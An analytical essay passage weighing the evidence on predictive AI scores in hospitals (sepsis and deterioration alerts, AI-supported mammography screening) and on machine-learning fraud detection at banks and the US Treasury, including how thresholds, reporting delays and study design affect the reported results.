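Edelson and Churpek receive royalties from a patent on eCART, so its first place needs independent confirmation. The researchers also calculated eCART and the public scores afterwards, whereas staff could see Epic's index and the Rothman Index at the time. Any deterioration that staff prevented by acting on those two indexes would therefore count against them. Results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, so this difference probably did not decide the ranking. However, studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt found Epic's index more accurate than NEWS. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deteriorations, and staff may have made some of those calls because they had seen the index.

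The more accurate the model, the more a hospital loses when it has to fall back on something else. On these figures, a hospital that lost Epic's index could go back to NEWS on paper without losing accuracy, if its nurses still knew how to use it. A hospital that lost eCART would have to follow up about 32% of stays instead of 20% to catch the same share of deteriorations.

A study of five hospitals in 2019 and 2020 also compared Epic's sepsis model with simple criteria. TechTarget reported that at higher thresholds the model was more accurate than the simple criteria but gave less timely warnings. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the threshold in question was several points higher than most of its customers used, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts.

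A 2026 review by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 external validations of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The average AUROC was 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.76 for the end-of-life model, which predicts death, 0.70 for the readmission model, 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.62 for the model that predicts missed appointments. All five averages were below Epic's reported figures, and those for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell outside Epic's confidence intervals.

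Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. This is a fair point about the sepsis score, since the review's search ended in August 2025, before the two large 2026 studies of the new version appeared. But by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, and the low average applies to that version.

### The same score at different hospitals

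Average accuracy figures hide large differences between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, in which the first sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more complex patients. The new model shows a similar pattern even after local retraining. Its AUROC was lowest at Michigan and Oregon, whose data came from large referral centres, and higher at Emory and MetroHealth, which also serve many patients with simpler problems.

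Measured accuracy depends heavily on which patients are in the test. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, and they are fairly easy to tell apart from seriously ill patients. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The median visit lasted about five hours at MetroHealth and 22 hours at Michigan, so MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92 may partly reflect a large number of easy cases. To know how well the model will work on inpatients, a ward manager needs a figure that covers only them.

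Other scores also vary between hospitals. The AUROC of Epic's Deterioration Index was 0.86 at the Yale hospital with the fewest transfers to intensive care, but 0.73 at the one where patients were oldest and most often needed a transfer. eCART's fell less, from 0.93 to 0.87. Accuracy does not always vary widely, though. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, at four community sites and found AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96. Community hospitals may resemble each other more than they resemble a large referral centre, so this result does not show how well the model would perform at one.

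### Adoption before independent testing

Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before the 2021 study showed that it performed poorly at Michigan. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, six months before its first external validation across several health systems appeared. Most of these hospitals evidently did not require published independent evidence before adopting the models.

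Convenience probably mattered more. A score from the hospital's electronic health record supplier can use data the hospital already holds, and it appears in software that staff already have open. Edelson and colleagues add that Epic gives hospitals incentives to use its algorithms. They also note that nobody had published a peer-reviewed account of how Epic developed and validated the Deterioration Index, the most widely available AI score of its kind.

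Still, early adoption doesn't prove that hospitals were careless. Most hospitals in the national surveys say they check all or most of their models for accuracy, though they rarely publish the results. Mass General Brigham tested the sepsis model silently on nearly 200,000 visits before deciding whether to use it. Researchers can hardly test a proprietary model until a hospital has installed it, so some adoption has to come before outside testing, but a few hospitals running the model silently would be enough.

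It is harder to explain why organisations kept using the first version. Three years after Epic released a replacement, more than 100 had not switched, although the replacement was more accurate wherever Wong and colleagues compared the two. Some may have built their routines around the old alerts. Others may have lacked the staff to retrain and test a new model, or left the old score running because nobody used it. Only the first group would depend on the model, and we cannot tell the three groups apart by counting installations.

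## Outcome studies in hospitals: whether patients do better

Outcome studies measure deaths, transfers to intensive care or missed cancers rather than accuracy, because an accurate warning score does not necessarily save lives. Staff may ignore its alerts or already know about the problem. A mediocre score can still help if it brings an experienced nurse to the bedside sooner.

### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

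Edelson and colleagues found the Epic Deterioration Index slightly less accurate than the simple NEWS score, yet it was used in one of the most favourable outcome studies. That study, published in NEJM AI in July 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals that had linked the index to their rapid response teams.

*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the arrangement. The index draws on 31 items in the health record. Scores below 30 are green, 30 to 59 yellow and above 60 red. A red score sends an alert to the response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

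The share of high-risk patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alerts, a relative drop of about 19%. Before any adjustment, the odds of death (the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors) fell by 24%, from 0.300 to 0.229. After adjustment, the odds fell by 18%.

The adjusted figure of 18% allows for differences between the patients in the two periods. An 18% fall in the odds lowers a risk of 23.1% to about 19.8%, or roughly 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. The raw figures show 45 fewer, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement seems to come from the later patients being at lower risk to begin with. Pennic calls the result an 18% reduction in mortality, but the reduction in risk is closer to 14%.

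Adjustment can correct only for differences that the hospitals recorded. RWJBarnabas Health piloted the alert system at its main academic hospital and then rolled it out rapidly to the other ten. It describes a comparison of patients before and after the change, with no control group of hospitals that went without the alerts over the same period. Any other improvement in care between the two periods therefore makes the programme look more effective.

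The rise in team visits is probably too small to explain the fall in deaths by itself. Response teams responded during 37.5% of high-risk patients' stays after the change, up from 25.3%, or about 12 more stays in every 100. At the average risk of death of 23.1%, about 2.8 of those 12 patients would have died. Saving all of them would still prevent fewer deaths than the 3.3 per 100 that the adjusted result implies. The extra patients may have been much sicker than average, or the teams may have arrived earlier for patients they would have seen anyway. Ward staff may also have acted on the alerts themselves, and some of the fall may be unrelated to the programme.

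The way the hospitals counted deaths could also have affected the results. If response teams prompted more conversations about end-of-life care, and more dying patients then moved to a hospice, deaths in hospital would fall without anyone living longer.

RWJBarnabas tested the score, the phone alert, the staff training and the response team as one package. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the lower mortality. He is also a senior executive of the health system, so the people judging the programme had helped to run it. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, shows that the organisation claimed success before the study appeared.

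*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* gives better evidence that alerts from the same index can change care. The study covered 9,938 patients on four wards and compared patients on either side of an alert threshold. The alert and the response to it reduced the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. But this study counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas in New Jersey they were the treatment. Nurses and doctors on the four wards responded to alerts together, so they may have dealt with problems before anyone needed to call the team. A hospital that adopts the index cannot tell from these two studies whether to expect more calls or fewer.

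### A sepsis score after four months

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint covering 101,138 inpatient encounters, reports an even larger relative fall in deaths after a hospital system made Epic's sepsis score visible to staff. The researchers trained models on data from before the change to estimate what would have happened to later patients without the score. For 14,254 later encounters, they expected a death rate of 1.82%, or about 259 deaths. The actual rate was 1.21%, or about 172 deaths. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected.

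The two periods are hard to compare. The earlier one ran for more than 14 months, from June 2023 to August 2024, and the later one for four, from 21 August to 26 December 2024. Only the earlier period includes January and February, when winter infections usually raise hospital deaths. It would be fairer to compare the later period with the same dates in 2023, which the data include.

The number of patients also fell. The earlier period has 86,884 encounters, or about 195 a day, and the later one has about 111 a day. Inpatient numbers rarely fall by 43% that suddenly, so the two periods may cover different wards or kinds of stay. The later period may also be missing some long stays because those patients were still in hospital when it ended, which would exclude some of the sickest.

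Sepsis was rarer in the later period. Early treatment might stop some infections from getting bad enough to count as sepsis, which would be a benefit. But if fewer patients arrived with serious infections, deaths and antibiotic use would fall even without the software. The study's models can correct for this only as far as the records show how ill each patient was. The study gives a reason to run a longer trial, but it is weak evidence that the score saved 87 lives.

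### Earlier programmes

A study at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care group, made a better comparison. Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor used a model fitted to health records to find ward patients at high risk of deteriorating. Nurses assigned to the programme reviewed flagged patients' records remotely and reported their findings to the hospital's rapid response team. Kaiser introduced the programme one hospital at a time, so researchers could compare flagged patients with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have it. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that patients in the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Because deaths were counted for 30 days wherever they occurred, a hospital could not improve its results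 by sending dying patients elsewhere.

Kaiser did not choose at random which hospitals went first, so some differences between them may remain, but Escobar and colleagues' comparison is still stronger than a simple before-and-after study. The remote nurses were a large part of the programme because they could discard false alerts before they reached a busy ward. Kaiser did not test the model without these nurses, so its results may not apply to a hospital that buys only the model.

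The best-known sepsis programme is TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. Their 2022 study covered five hospitals, where TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The main analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

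The TREWS study compared prompt and slow responses among patients who all had TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is easy to recognise or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* similarly notes that nobody had randomised the clinicians' responses.

Even if the whole difference came from TREWS, it would be much smaller than the benefit in the Epic preprint. If 6.6% of the preprint's later patients had sepsis, as in the 2021 Michigan study, lowering their risk of death by 3.3 percentage points would prevent about 31 deaths, compared with the 87 that the preprint implies.

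*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* shows how such comparisons can mislead. Of 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert, the researchers put 1,409 in the intervention group because staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. The rest formed the "usual care" group. About 15 patients in the intervention group and about 31 in the usual care group had a cardiac arrest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had come, could end up in the usual care group because of the arrest itself. The method can therefore make a prompt response look protective even if it has no effect.

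St Michael's Hospital in Toronto used a machine-learning system called CHARTwatch to alert staff on its general medicine ward. Verma and colleagues (2024) reported in the Canadian Medical Association Journal that the death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. The adjusted relative reduction was 26%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 45% reduction to no effect. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes another favourable study from the same year, in which staff were 43% more likely to step up a patient's care when they received the alerts, and those patients were less likely to die.

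These programmes may all work. But a hospital whose new alerts make no difference has little reason to publish its results, so the published results are probably better than the average hospital's.

### Trials that assign alerts at random

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the alerts. Researchers often randomise whole wards, since a nurse who has learned to look for trouble in one patient will look for it in the next. But patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so a trial of 60,000 patients on 74 wards gives less certainty than one that randomises 60,000 patients individually.

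The most striking result comes from CONCERN, a 2025 trial of this kind that covered 60,893 hospital encounters on 74 units in two American health systems. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients on units with the warning system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the system, and stays were about 11% shorter.

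CONCERN's machine-learning model, unusually, looks for patterns in how nurses document their patients. A worried nurse tends to check and record more often, and the system makes that worry visible to other staff. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise. It depends on nurses keeping their skills and habits, and could lose the signal it needs if a hospital automated its charting or cut nurses' time with patients.

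Alerts based on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, also did well in a randomised trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. A model read each patient's ECG and warned the physician if it estimated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% in the control group. Staff have no paper method for estimating this risk from an ECG, so if such a tool failed, it would leave a larger gap than a vital-signs score would.

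Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have mainly shown faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two. In one, at an American emergency department, researchers added a flag in the health record and an automatic message to a pharmacist for 285 patients with sepsis, while 313 received standard care. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

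The second trial, at a Thai hospital, had 574 patients with sepsis. A machine-learning alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but cut the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46. The model had an AUROC of 0.93, but it could save little time because staff were already quick. The two sepsis studies in the review that reported fewer deaths were both non-randomised. Their contrast with the randomised trials does not show that sepsis alerts fail to save lives, because trials of about 600 patients are too small to rule out a modest effect on mortality.

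Duke's hospitals once built automatic warnings based on NEWS into their electronic health record. According to the Duke Institute of Health Innovation, the warnings did not effectively reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and they caused significant alarm fatigue among nurses. Duke has since replaced them with machine-learning models, the latest introduced in May 2025. In April 2026 it was still studying that model's effect on patients.

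Reviews also support a more cautious view than the successful trials do. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that response systems based on early warning scores brought, at best, small and inconsistent reductions in deaths, cardiac arrests and intensive care admissions. Many of those systems used simple scores such as NEWS, so the finding may not apply to newer models. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* lists 70 outcomes reported by its studies, 6 of which were lower mortality. Many of the other 64 concerned accuracy or earlier warning, so they were not necessarily failures.

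Adoption is widening despite weak evidence that these tools reduce deaths. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins, the university that developed TREWS. *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (epocrates, 2026) notes that clearance makes federal reimbursement possible, so hospitals can more easily afford the tool.

### Replacing the second reader of a mammogram

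The strongest trial of AI in diagnosis is MASAI, a study of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and the trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

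The final results cover two years of follow-up, long enough to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Screening missed some of these cancers, and others grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with totals from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the sensitivity and the number of interval cancers.

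| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives, and it cut radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, as the rate was 12% lower with AI and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because that range includes no difference, AusDoc's headline claims more than the trial proved.

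Screening found the 76 extra cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the others would presumably have been found at a later screening or after the two years, but some might never have caused harm. Detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity but exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. Unnecessary diagnosis is less of a worry here because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the gain in sensitivity did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial did not measure deaths, and only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

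These good results could still lead screening programmes to depend on the software. Standard screening needs 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% reduction leaves 1,120, so about 120 women get a second reader. A programme staffed for 1,120 readings would have to do 79% more to return to the old method, and radiologists take years to train.

Suppose such a programme screens 1,000 women a week and loses the software for four weeks. Its radiologists could double-read mammograms for 560 women a week, as they did before the software, so 1,760 women would be waiting when it came back. New examinations would then fill the radiologists' normal hours, and they would have to work overtime to clear the backlog. Reading a mammogram is less urgent than responding to a deteriorating patient, but the wait would delay some cancer diagnoses.

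The programme could instead have one radiologist read each mammogram without AI. It has enough staff for that, but nobody could infer from MASAI how many cancers a radiologist working alone would miss, either on the first day of an outage or after years of working with the software's marks. The trial found that AI plus one or two readers is a good replacement for two readers, but it had no group with a single reader and no software.

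Screening programmes have reasons to redeploy the radiologists' time that AI saves. The researchers link the case for adoption to shortages of health workers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said in a press release quoted by AJMC that radiologists could spend the time on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. This would help other patients, but it would also leave nobody in reserve to do the second readings, so a programme that stopped using AI would have to find radiologists for them again. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that starting takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems.

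A region could limit its dependence on AI by keeping some double reading regardless of the score. Giving a random 10% of the low-scoring examinations a second reading would add about 88 readings per 1,000 women. This would still save about 40% of the original workload and would reveal some of the cancers that a single reader with AI misses.

### Poor scores and fewer deaths

At Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model did no better than chance at predicting sepsis before doctors suspected it. TREWS, software for the same task, seems to have helped patients at five other hospitals. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of this difference to design, since the makers of TREWS involved clinicians from the start. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The two models differed in their training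 data and in what they were built to predict, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results came from involving clinicians.

How much patients benefit depends on how many useful alerts staff act on and how much acting on them helps. In the 2021 Michigan study, Epic's model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time. If staff had acted on all of those alerts, and earlier treatment lowered the risk of death by the 3.3 percentage points reported for TREWS, about six more patients would have survived. If they had acted on only 13%, the expected number would have been less than one, even though the model's accuracy was the same. But to save those six patients, staff would also have had to look into the other 6,788 hospital stays the model flagged, and that time might have done more good elsewhere.

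Who receives the alert may also matter. Duke's NEWS alerts burdened ward nurses and did not effectively reduce deaths. RWJBarnabas sent alerts from a similarly accurate score to critical care specialists, and deaths fell. The hospitals and study designs differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Kaiser programme, where nurses screened the alerts first.

A programme may save lives through parts other than the learned model. Training can make ward staff call for help sooner, and a response team that visits more patients will help some of them, however it chooses them. To find out how much the model adds, a health system could give every hospital the same training and response team, then randomly assign some hospitals to use the model and others to use NEWS. If deaths fell equally in both groups, a hospital could lose the model and keep most of the benefit,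 provided it still had the team. If deaths fell much further with the model, the hospital would have a good reason to use it and would need to plan more carefully for its loss.

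## Operating data from bank fraud monitoring

Most of the public evidence on bank fraud systems consists of yearly totals of money lost and money saved, whereas hospital researchers have compared patients with and without a warning score. The institutions that run the fraud systems usually supply these totals themselves. How useful the totals are as evidence depends on how a bank decides to stop a payment and when it learns whether that decision was right.

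### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose a customer uses her phone to send £900 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's software checks her account history, including how much she usually sends and to whom. It also checks whether she is using her own phone and whether anything about the phone has changed recently. It then looks at the payee, including the account's age and whether other customers have reported it. Some banks add data on how a person types or moves through the app. BioCatch, which sells such software, claims in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, that these habits can reveal a fraudster even when he logs in with valid credentials.

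The software turns these facts into numbers, such as the size of the payment relative to her average over the past three months. A learned model combines the numbers into a score, which the bank's systems use along with its rules to decide how to handle the payment. The bank approves a payment with a low score. If the score is somewhat higher, it shows the customer a warning or asks her to confirm. It holds a payment with a high score for a member of staff to review, and refuses one with a very high score or a blacklisted payee. All this takes a fraction of a second, apart from the customer's reply and any staff review.

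A bank's challenge to a payment works only if the customer answers it. Javelin Strategy & Research, a US research firm, found that 55% of consumers who received a fraud alert from their bank did not respond because they feared the alert was itself a scam, according to Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*. When customers don't respond, the bank has to decide without hearing from the person who knows whether the payment is legitimate.

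Faster payments also leave staff less time to review suspected fraud. Since 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that settle within seconds. In a survey commissioned by BioCatch, banks in continental Europe reviewed 46% of fraud cases manually on average, and German banks reviewed more than half, according to The Paypers' *Half of German banking heads report rising fraud losses* (2026). Nobody can review a payment in a few seconds, so the bank must either delay it or investigate after the money has gone.

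Banks monitor for money laundering separately from fraud, looking for patterns over weeks or months, such as an account that receives many small deposits and quickly sends the money abroad. Alerts go into a queue for staff, who may report the customer to the authorities or close the account. A mistake in these checks can therefore lead to a customer losing her account, whereas a mistake in fraud scoring usually affects only one payment.

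Banks also screen payments against lists of sanctioned people and companies, and they do this in real time. FinScan, which sells screening software, says its latest changes to trade finance document screening typically reduce false positives by three to eight times, according to The Paypers' *FinScan strengthens AML screening and real-time payments coverage*. The company's claim doesn't include the starting rate of false positives or the number of true matches missed. Both matter because a bank can cut false positives without improving its software. In the example of the bank with 1,000,000 payments, raising the alert threshold cut false positives to a tenth but doubled the missed frauds.

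### What a threshold costs

Whether that higher threshold is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. This example assumes that all the payments are card payments and that each fraud would cost the bank £158, the average UK loss per case of card fraud in 2025. It also assumes that each alert takes five minutes to review, at a cost of £2.50, and that reviewers recognise every fraud they see. The cost of stopping an honest payment is harder to know, since it includes calls to the bank and customers who switch to another card. The last row of the table assumes it is £5.

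| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds stopped | 600 | 800 |
| Losses prevented | £94,800 | £126,400 |
| Honest payments stopped | 999 | 9,990 |
| Cost of reviewing alerts | £3,998 | £26,975 |
| Net benefit, ignoring honest customers | £90,803 | £99,425 |
| Net benefit at £5 per honest payment stopped | £85,808 | £49,475 |

The lower threshold looks better if the bank ignores the cost to honest customers, and much worse if it counts that cost as £5 per customer. The two thresholds break even at a cost of about 96p per customer.

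The calculation comes out differently for bank transfers because the sums are larger. The average UK loss in 2025 was about £2,324 when fraudsters tricked victims into sending the money themselves. If the model performed equally well on transfers and the bank bore the full loss, the lower threshold would be worthwhile as long as stopping an honest payment cost less than about £49. But customers bore 85% of losses from credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From The EBA And ECB Joint 2025 Report*. A bank that paid only the other 15% would break even at about £5. Rules on who pays for fraud can therefore change how many payments a bank stops, even if its model stays the same.

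A bank can apply the same reasoning to a single payment if its model's score is an accurate probability of fraud. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss if the payment is fraudulent, *c* the cost of stopping an honest payment and *r* the cost of a review. Stopping the payment is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c* + *r*, or in other words if

*p* > (*c* + *r*) / (*L* + *c*).

With the costs in the table, the bank should stop a £158 card payment if the probability of fraud is above 4.6%, and a £2,324 transfer if it is above 0.3%. Banks can reduce *c* by sending customers a challenge instead of refusing the payment, provided customers reply.

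Many banks currently seem to put a low value on *c*. In FICO's survey, reducing customer friction ranked last among investment priorities, although 41% of North American respondents described their false positive rates as high or very high.

### Late answers and changing methods

A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer reads a statement or the goods fail to arrive. Investment and romance scams take longer to discover. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, which can be years after the payment, so many of the cases in its 2025 figures probably began before 2025.

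Delays in reporting fraud make a model look better than it is. Suppose a bank has stopped 800 of 1,000 frauds and customers have so far reported only half of the 200 it missed. Its records then show 800 frauds stopped out of 900, a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%. If the bank retrains the model now, it will teach the model that the 100 unreported frauds were honest payments. It could wait a year for the reports to come in, but the model would then learn from methods that criminals may no longer use.

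British banks now ask for a one-time passcode before many online card payments, and fraudsters respond by talking customers into revealing the code. UK Finance says they use the codes to make single purchases or to register the victim's card in a digital wallet. These security measures have still helped to reduce the average loss in online and telephone card fraud, which fell from £300 to £132 per case in a decade. But the number of such cases rose by 13% in 2025, to 3.2 million, the highest on record. Smaller thefts are also harder to find with a model that looks for unusual amounts.

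Investment scams pose a similar difficulty. They often start with small payments that look normal, so by the time the victim sends a large sum, the payee is already familiar. The victim also believes in the investment and may ignore the bank's warnings.

A fraud can also pass through several institutions. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* cites the head of the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, as saying that no single institution can see every part of the chain. The victim's bank may see only an ordinary transfer, while the receiving bank sees a new account that empties as soon as money arrives. Banks can close part of this gap by pooling data, but they then risk sharing the same blind spots.

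### The US Treasury's cheque programme

The US Treasury has published more about its results than most operators of fraud models. Since late 2022 it has used machine learning to look for anomalies in the paper cheques it issues. When the software finds one, Treasury warns the bank, which can stop the payment or help get the money back. In Federal News Network's *Treasury giving agencies a fighting chance to prevent fraud*, an official credited the software with stopping over $500 million in fraudulent payments. Treasury had run about 40 million cheques through it by then.

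The US Treasury's fraud detection process using AI recovered $375 million in its first fiscal year, which ended in September 2023 (*Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). The figure for the following year was about $1 billion. In January 2026, Treasury official Renata Miskell told a House subcommittee that the department had prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in cheque fraud in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined (*Statement of Renata Miskell*, 2026). That implies roughly $0.9 billion for 2025, so the growth of the first two years seems to have stopped.

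All these amounts are Treasury's own counts. They imply that Treasury would have recovered none of the money without the software, which is unlikely because banks and payees report some stolen cheques anyway. Treasury also sped up its procedure for recovering money from banks during the same period, which would have brought in more money with any method of detection. Cheque fraud was rising too, by 385% nationwide since the pandemic according to Treasury, so even a programme that caught a constant share would have recovered more each year. Neither the first announcement nor Miskell's testimony includes an outside audit of the totals or the number of honest cheques that the software flagged. Treasury declined to give specific examples because of the nature of the operations, according to The Hill's *Treasury Department uses AI to recover $1 billion in fraud*.

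News coverage often mixed the cheque programme with Treasury's other work. Government Executive (2024) reported that Treasury credited its combined measures with preventing or recovering over $4 billion in fiscal 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Only about a quarter of the $4 billion came from the machine-learning work on cheques. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has also examined AI at Treasury. However, GovCIO Media & Research's *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says* describes Do Not Pay, a separate system that checks payees against data such as death records, so an endorsement of it would not confirm the cheque figures.

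Even if the cheque figures are right, Treasury depends on this software for only a small part of its payments, because 98% are electronic. Treasury sends about 1.4 billion payments a year, worth $6.9 trillion, according to Gizmodo's *US Treasury Says AI Tools Prevented $1 Billion of Fraud in 2024*.

### Why losses rise or fall

For ordinary banks, the most detailed official or industry-wide figures come from Britain. UK Finance collects them from 35 firms, including HSBC and Danske Bank, but publishes totals rather than each firm's results. It checks the data for errors and implausible changes, and the firms use agreed definitions. In 2025 they reported fraud losses of £1.28 billion, 4% more than in 2024. They also said they had stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 attempted. Fraud is unauthorised when someone other than the account holder makes the payment. The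 shares in the table come from UK Finance's figures for money stopped and money lost.

| Type of fraud | Lost, 2024 | Lost, 2025 | Share stopped, 2024 | Share stopped, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £592.5m | £594.9m | 67% | 69% |
| Online, mobile and telephone banking | £143.5m | £104.4m | 65% | 70% |
| Payments that victims authorised | £484.0m | £576.4m | no figure | no figure |

Card fraud losses hardly changed, although attempted card fraud rose by 8%. If banks had stopped the same share of attempted fraud as in 2024, they would have lost about £46 million more. On these figures, better detection can account for at most that amount, and some of it may be due to passcodes or other security measures.

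The amount of fraud stopped is also less certain than the amount lost. If a thief tries to buy a £500 television at five shops and the bank refuses each time, it has refused £2,500, though the thief wanted only one television. Unless the definitions exclude repeated attempts, these inflate the total and make the bank's fraud prevention look more effective. Honest payments that the bank blocked and nobody disputed could also add to the total.

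In online, mobile and telephone banking, banks stopped 10% less fraud by value, but attempted fraud fell by about 16%, so the share they stopped rose. Fraudsters may have given up on well-defended accounts, which would be a success for the banks, or they may have found that tricking customers was easier.

The figures for authorised fraud suggest that many of them did. Losses rose by 19% overall, but not for every type of scam. Losses from frauds in which the criminal poses as the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to a record low of £55.5 million, and UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during the payment probably caused the fall. Losses from investment scams rose by 40% in one year to a record £221.5 million, even though the same banks were presumably using much the same models against both types of scam.

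BioCatch counted 62% more attempted scams in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. If attempts grew that fast while losses grew by 19%, the banks must have stopped a larger share or lost less on each attempt. But BioCatch sells fraud detection, and its count depends on what its software classifies as an attempted scam.

People also stop fraud without any score. In April 2025, two customers went into a bank branch to withdraw £15,000 for roofers who had already taken £16,000 and were waiting outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested the two men in the van. UK Finance credits the scheme that trains branch staff to make such calls with saving £58.8 million in 2025. It also says a specialist police unit funded by banks saved £273 million, more than four times as much as the year before.

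Losses have risen in the rest of Europe too. The EBA (2025), the EU's banking authority, and the ECB (2025) put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments because the total value of payments also rose. In the euro area alone, fraud reached €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). Fraudulent credit transfers rose by about 15%, while card fraud fell slightly. Many victims now authorise the transfer themselves, so older controls that look for stolen card details and passwords may miss the fraud.

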